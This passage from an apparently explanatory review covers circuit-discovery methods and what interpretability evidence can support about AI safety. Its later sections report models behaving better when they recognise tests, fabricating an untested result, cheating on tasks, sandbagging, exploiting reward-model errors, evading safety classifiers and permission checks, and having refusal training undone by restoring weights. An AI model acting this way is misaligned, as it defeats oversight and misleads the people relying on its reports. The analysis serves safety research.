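This can't be why plain EAP also beat exact patching on the planted circuit, because the gradient at the clean run would be zero for M and B too. Sample size may matter more there, since exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Suppose an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The average of exact measurements on ten prompts would typically be off by about 0.32, while the average of estimates that were each 0.1 too high would typically be off by only about 0.10 over 1,000 prompts.

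Exact patching did better when Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the methods on attention heads, using five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The scores below use their logarithmic average over circuit sizes. For exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG, "signed" rankings start with the heads whose removal hurts the right answer most, while "by size" rankings order heads by the size of the effect, regardless of its direction.

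| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner, the paper's own method, patches random sets of heads, makes heads from the most damaging sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets. It can also hold later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. Training on sets worked better than training on single heads, which supports the first explanation for exact patching's failures. But exact patching of single heads was only 0.01 behind on kill and net, and keeping the sign of the effect mattered more than replacing single-head scores with set-based ones. JuntaLearner's clearest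 advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

### The latest standings

In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. A combination of EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. Another entry resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign, which gave it some of the best CMD scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a version of RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

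By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, led the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns one score for each unit by gradient descent. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size, largely replaces the lower-scoring units with their contrast values, and adjusts the scores to improve the output. A single training run therefore ranks the units for circuits of every size.

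A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' margin for the right answer was more than five times the full model's. That is a strong result if the aim is to find units that promote an answer, but it is a poor description of what the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's published circuits on the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model, and their totals imply an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A random ranking of edges scores about 0.7, which is also better than MAttr's average. However, MAttr recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits than JuntaLearner, which is an advantage for finding a small set of units that is sufficient for the task.

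### Whether circuits stay the same

A second researcher might find a different circuit even if the first circuit scored well on one set of prompts. Joseph Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that common circuit scores are not robust to changes in the experimental setup. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied the circuits themselves, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task. They resampled each dataset 100 times, and separately varied the wording, the contrast, how scores were averaged and the attribution method.

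The stability tests compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or about 0.33. Small changes in the data or settings often produced very different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the method. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on the IOI prompts, and the effects still varied widely. The edges therefore do matter more on some prompts than on others, and an average effect depends on the prompts as well as the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so averaging across templates can give a result that fits none of them.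 It also presents a variant of EAP-IG whose circuits changed no more under resampling than the original's, and often less, with comparable faithfulness.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined how consistent circuits are within a task and how specific they are to it. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit contained the top 10% of units, and a task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is.

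| Measure | Method | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit did nearly as much damage to other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but the neurons in them varied widely from one example to the next. SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Li and Subramani removed units by setting them to zero, which is a drastic change for a whole MLP, but they reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

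The circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3-1.7B. Signed EAP-IG was among the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because many of the same heads ranked highly for every task. Showing that a circuit is specific to one behaviour therefore requires testing it on others.

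### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, reasoning that the units responsible for a behaviour are a natural place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly. For each fact, they applied causal tracing to the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, then used ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, to write a false answer into one MLP layer at a time.

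Tracing did not show where to edit, because facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were generally not easier to change there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

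ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and the layer's influence probably reflects mostly the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit made the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

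An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and layer 9 adds nothing. Tracing correctly identifies layer 5. A researcher then edits layer 9 so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Rome", and the model answers "Rome". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information accumulated in others. They conclude that tracing shows where a forward pass carries the information, not where changing the weights works best.

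The result refutes the inference that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. It doesn't refute localisation itself, because it doesn't show that the tracing effects were wrong. It also weakens the common converse argument that a successful edit proves the researcher found where the model stored something. Li and Subramani regard the finding as consistent with their own, since editing a component that many tasks share may also affect unrelated behaviour.

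Localisation can guide changes to the weights when it scores those changes directly. Arora and colleagues used MAttr to find which differences between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model make it refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values raised the score for harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, a test not used in the search, from 27.1 to 99.3. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.5%. The choice of weights mattered, at least for preserving the model's other abilities. Restoring 1% selected with a gradient method raised the harmfulness score almost as much, to 95.8, but reduced performance on an instruction-following test from 74.7% to 47.5%, whereas the MAttr selection reduced it only to 71.7%.

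### Four causes of disagreement

When two methods disagree about a unit, the disagreement can have four causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Attribution patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small 27th on IOI, and exact patching ranks it 7th. | Patch the unit exactly, on enough prompts. |
| Different estimands | The name mover L9H9 ranks 1st by PIE and 12th by TIE. | Write out which values change and which stay fixed. |
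| Different contrast inputs | The induction heads matter on IOI when the contrast uses unrelated names, but much less when it swaps the two names. | Run both methods on the same pairs of prompts. |
| Different units | Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across examples, and circuits of neurons don't. | Compare the methods on the same units. |

When two methods disagree, only approximation error makes one of the answers wrong. More computation removes this error, as it does the error from using too few prompts. More computation would not make PIE agree with TIE, or tracing with editing, because these are different quantities. Changing the contrast input also changes the behaviour under study. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrast prompt replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than producing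 the right name.

Disagreements between results often have several causes at once. Exact patching did poorly on the benchmark and well in the tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but the two comparisons used different units, models, numbers of examples and scores, so neither shows which difference mattered. The low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP is easier to investigate because Li and Subramani gave both methods the same prompts, contrasts and units, which leaves approximation error and the different ways the two methods assign joint effects as possible causes. The models in that study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, few enough to patch each one exactly and see which method comes closer to the TIE.

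## What each kind of claim can support about safety

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The rate rose to about 8% when its researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) attribute the original result to the model recognising the tests and choosing its behaviour to pass them. The experiment shows only that changing one direction changed behaviour on those tests. It doesn't establish that explanation, or that 8% is the rate to expect in ordinary use.

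### Claims from weakest to strongest

The table lists the claims that researchers make about units and behaviour, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Method that can support it | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is active when the behaviour occurs | Probe, or a description of the activations in words | An intervention on the unit |
| The output is locally sensitive to the unit | Gradient | An exact patch, because a gradient covers only small changes |
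| The unit receives a share of the output score | LRP, conductance | The rule or baseline, and a patch if the claim concerns behaviour |
| Changing the unit changes behaviour on tested inputs | Patching, steering | Controls with random directions, and checks for side effects |
| The behaviour needs the unit | Noising | Other replacement values, and a second test with likely backups removed |
| The unit suffices for the behaviour | Denoising | Evidence that the patch works through the model's normal pathway |
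| No other route produces the behaviour | Ablating groups of units | A limit on the effects of missed units and combinations |
| The result holds in deployment | Repeating the test on inputs from deployment | Continued monitoring after release |

The order is only rough, since in the redundant network M is sufficient for the output but not necessary. A share of the score also isn't always better evidence about behaviour than a gradient. In the same network, LRP attributes half of the output to M, while the gradient correctly predicts that removing M will change nothing.

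The last row applies to all the others. A probe that detects deception in a test set, or a steering vector that prevents it there, may fail on users' conversations.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl's three levels help show what the evidence for a claim can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply them to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal as their example.

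- **Association:** A classifier predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that someone can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the model uses the information.
- **Intervention:** Researchers replace the activations, and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.
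- **Counterfactual:** On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, researchers ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that forward pass and doesn't automatically carry over to other prompts.

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Even at the right level, the evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two models may respond identically to every test so far but differ on the next.

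A gradient describes the effect of a very small intervention. Relevance doesn't fit any of the levels well, because it only divides up one output.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a claim about setting a specific unit to a specific value, which a researcher with the model's weights can check by patching. If the model samples its words, the researcher must also reuse the same random numbers, because otherwise the answer might change even without the patch. Their doubt is more justified for claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have told the truth if it hadn't recognised a test, a researcher must know which activations make up the recognition and which to leave alone.

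In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the methods had shown. Typical cases described patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The count depends on how strictly one reads such words, and they treat the gaps as potential, partly because the field has no settled vocabulary. The study is therefore stronger evidence of loose language than of errors in half the findings.

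### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test and misbehave afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an attempt to measure how this awareness affects the model's behaviour.

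The researchers first looked for signs of awareness in their automated audits, in which another model puts Claude into invented situations. They used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words, and left out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. They found some form of awareness in 7.6% of Claude's turns, and in most of these Claude didn't mention it. In 465 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside the company, they found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This difference in awareness might make Claude behave differently in the audits than in ordinary work, although Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

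They then built three steering vectors from pairs of matched prompts. For the first, which represented test awareness, one prompt in each pair showed an agent recognising that it was being tested, and the other showed an agent that didn't. The vector was the difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt. The second vector represented being monitored, and the third represented behaving differently when observed. They subtracted a vector at every layer while the model was being audited.

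Inhibiting the vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the vectors inhibited, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

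To check whether any steering vector of this size would disturb the model, the researchers also steered with vectors from pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They set the steering strength to a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the middle layer, roughly the greatest strength that kept garbled or otherwise unusual output negligible.

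These precautions support the claim that the vectors affected behaviour in the audits, but they give weaker support for the label "evaluation awareness". Suspicion that a request is a test and suspicion that it is harmful may share a direction, and losing the second kind would also make the model more cooperative with misuse. Trains are too unrelated to either kind of suspicion to serve as a control that distinguishes them. A stricter control would be a vector for general caution, built from prompts that don't involve a test.

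The small effect on deception is also hard to interpret. The model may be honest whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have left enough of that recognition to keep it honest. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, with slightly different scenarios from those in its main audit. When it repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, inhibiting the same three vectors raised deception more than it had in earlier models, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for the next.

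### Reading activations without changing them

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an analysis that used a natural language autoencoder, which converts the activation at one token into a description in words. A Claude model with access to these descriptions read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the internal state of the model under study differed from what it wrote. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of that model.

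In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the statement that it had never run the experiment.

The transcript alone shows that the report was false. The descriptions add evidence that the model fabricated its result knowingly and not through confusion, but this evidence is correlational. The activation carries information from earlier in the conversation, including the absence of any tool, and the autoencoder might pick up this information even if it played no part in the model's answer. Testing whether this information affected the answer would require an intervention, such as patching in an activation from a matched conversation in which the model had really run the game.

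The same difficulty affects a more prominent number, the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, this share was 43%, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the descriptions connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

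The objection is sound, because the score is defined by a causal claim, that awareness shaped a choice, but the evidence is one model's judgement of another tool's descriptions. Awareness could also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The September system card lists cases in which the descriptions presented the situation as a test and the model behaved well, and others in which the model apparently believed the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action, because of that belief or despite it.

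An experiment on the input gives an estimate without access to activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%, respectively.

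This is the total effect of the added line in one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line might also work partly as a hint to behave well, so a fair comparison would include a line that draws attention to behaviour without mentioning a test. The two prompts would make a good pair for activation patching. Someone with access to the weights could copy the supposed direction for evaluation awareness from one run to the other and measure how much of the 27-percentage-point difference it accounts for. That would connect the direction to an independently observable effect on behaviour.

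### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. They looked for latents whose activity had increased, then used those latents to steer the model.

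The latent with the strongest effect responded to toxic characters in text. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. Its activity helped predict which models were misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Steering with a latent in both directions provides stronger evidence than the rise in activity that started the search. The steering step is necessary because, in its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no clear correlation between how far training had shifted a latent's activity and how strongly steering with that latent affected behaviour.

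The experiment supports the claim that the direction can produce misaligned answers in one model and reduce them in another. It doesn't show that this direction is the only route to misalignment, since OpenAI's researchers found several persona latents that affected it. Choosing the most effective of many candidates tends to exaggerate its effect on the prompts used for the choice, so the size of the effect should be measured on new prompts. The name "toxic persona" needs the same separate tests as any other label.

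Developers can treat a rise in the latent's activity during training as a reason to examine the model more closely. This is useful, though narrower than explaining misalignment. The absence of a rise is only weak reassurance, because another kind of training might produce misalignment through other latents.

### An audit with a known answer

In published cases, researchers can rarely check whether an explanation is correct, because nobody knows the model's real objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a known objective. They taught it about errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

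Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using SAE latents, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

Because the answer was known, this is good evidence that an audit can succeed. It doesn't show how much the SAE latents contributed, because the successful teams also had other kinds of access. Three successes are also too few to estimate a success rate. If auditors with full access succeeded only 37% of the time, three independent teams would still all succeed about 5% of the time.

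The exercise also used a model that did have a hidden objective. We would need to know how often auditors miss a hidden objective to interpret a clean audit, and how often they report one in a model that has none to interpret an alarming audit. Repeating the exercise with many models, including some without hidden objectives, would measure both error rates.

### Claims that something is absent

One successful, well-controlled intervention is enough to show that a unit can cause deception. But to show that a model doesn't deceive, or that removing a unit has removed every route to deception, a researcher has to account for every untested case. This is hard even when the only question is how often a behaviour occurs.

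Suppose that a model shows no failure on n independent prompts and fails at a true rate of p. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that 300 independent prompts all produce clean results is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Higher failure rates make that outcome even less likely, so 300 clean results put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. For n clean prompts, the limit is approximately 3/n, so 500 give a limit of 0.6%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

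The September system card provides a real example. Anthropic checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to appear less capable. A grader model graded 300 random transcripts from cybersecurity tests, and 500 from chemical and biological weapons tests using a version of the tested model without refusal training. It found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If we take the grader's findings at face value, the upper limits on the rate of such sandbagging are 1% and 0.6%.

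Three things can make the true limits higher. If the grader notices only half of all sandbagging, the 1% limit becomes 2%. If the 300 transcripts came from only 30 tasks, and the model sandbagged on either every attempt at a task or none, there would in effect be only 30 observations and the limit would rise to 9.5%. The limits also apply only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so a clean result on tests that a model recognises as tests puts no limit on its behaviour when it doesn't recognise them, as the rise from 0% to 8% in Sonnet 4.5 illustrates.

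Rare failures can matter when a model does a lot of work. Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a random sample of 300 completions would contain no cases 97% of the time, while a million completions would contain about 100.

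In one incident, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned them. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this part of the incident was an accident. That interpretation is reasonable, but it assumes that the autoencoder had a latent for an intention to cheat and that this latent would have been active if the model had intended to cheat.

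Interventions can also miss causes. An auditor who tests one unit at a time would find no effect from M or B in the redundant network, and if a third unit had the same effect, testing every pair would also find nothing. Self-repair can hide a cause in the same way. The random-subset test helps little in these cases because it relies on effects roughly adding up.

An absence claim can still be useful if it states its limits. A reader can estimate an upper limit on how often the model sandbags from "We found no sandbagging in 300 transcripts, with a grader that catches 90% of planted cases", but not from "The model doesn't sandbag".

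### Judging a tool by its use

One reply is that developers don't need to explain the mechanism if a tool works. Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safer system. Their leading example is suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, which helped repair a test that had stopped working.

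They also argue from their own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether the latents were useful. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested whether classifiers built on a few latents work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers. They had expected this to be true, but it was mostly false.

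Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal. They cite the same failure of SAE classifiers as an example, and argue that the training data wasn't enough to determine which features would still work elsewhere.

Both positions judge a method by whether it works on data it hasn't seen, so they are closer than they sound. The pragmatic case is strongest when the proxy is nearly the same as the goal. A company that wants to catch agents covering up their mistakes can measure how many known cover-ups a monitor catches and how many harmless transcripts it flags, without working out what any latent represents. The case is weaker when nobody has collected examples of the important failures. A monitor might catch 95 of 100 known cover-ups because they all involve deleted files,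 but miss a new one that involves a misleading report.

A tool can also stop working when the model changes. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during its later training. A monitor that passed its tests before such training would need to pass them again afterwards.

Relevance methods now have a use of this kind. The Jacobian lens is an Anthropic tool that uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that uses LRP in the backward passes and leaves out groups of activations that give poor readouts. In their evaluations, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. This is a reason to use LRP in the lens whether or not its shares divide an output score correctly. The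 evaluations don't show that removing a concept found by the lens would change the answer.

### How developers weigh the evidence

A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into words has been easier.

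Lindsey also gives reasons based on the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Investigators also want to know what led models to act in incidents such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and the models' written reasoning may not show this.

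Monitoring and incident investigation need different evidence. A monitor can rely on associations, as long as the developer measures its misses and false alarms on realistic data. Investigators who attribute an incident to an internal state are claiming that the model would have acted differently without it, so they need to intervene on that state in the same transcript. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text descriptions of activations, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is appropriate, given how little has been published about their error rates.

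METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's wider argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

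We would expect this pattern of evidence if claims of absence are the hardest to support. A claim that a model has no harmful objectives depends on the coverage of every test. A limit on what the model can do protects against harm whatever its objectives are, though this protection weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews. With access to the model, reviewers could choose their own contrast prompts, repeat the steering with their own controls, and test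 units that the company left out.
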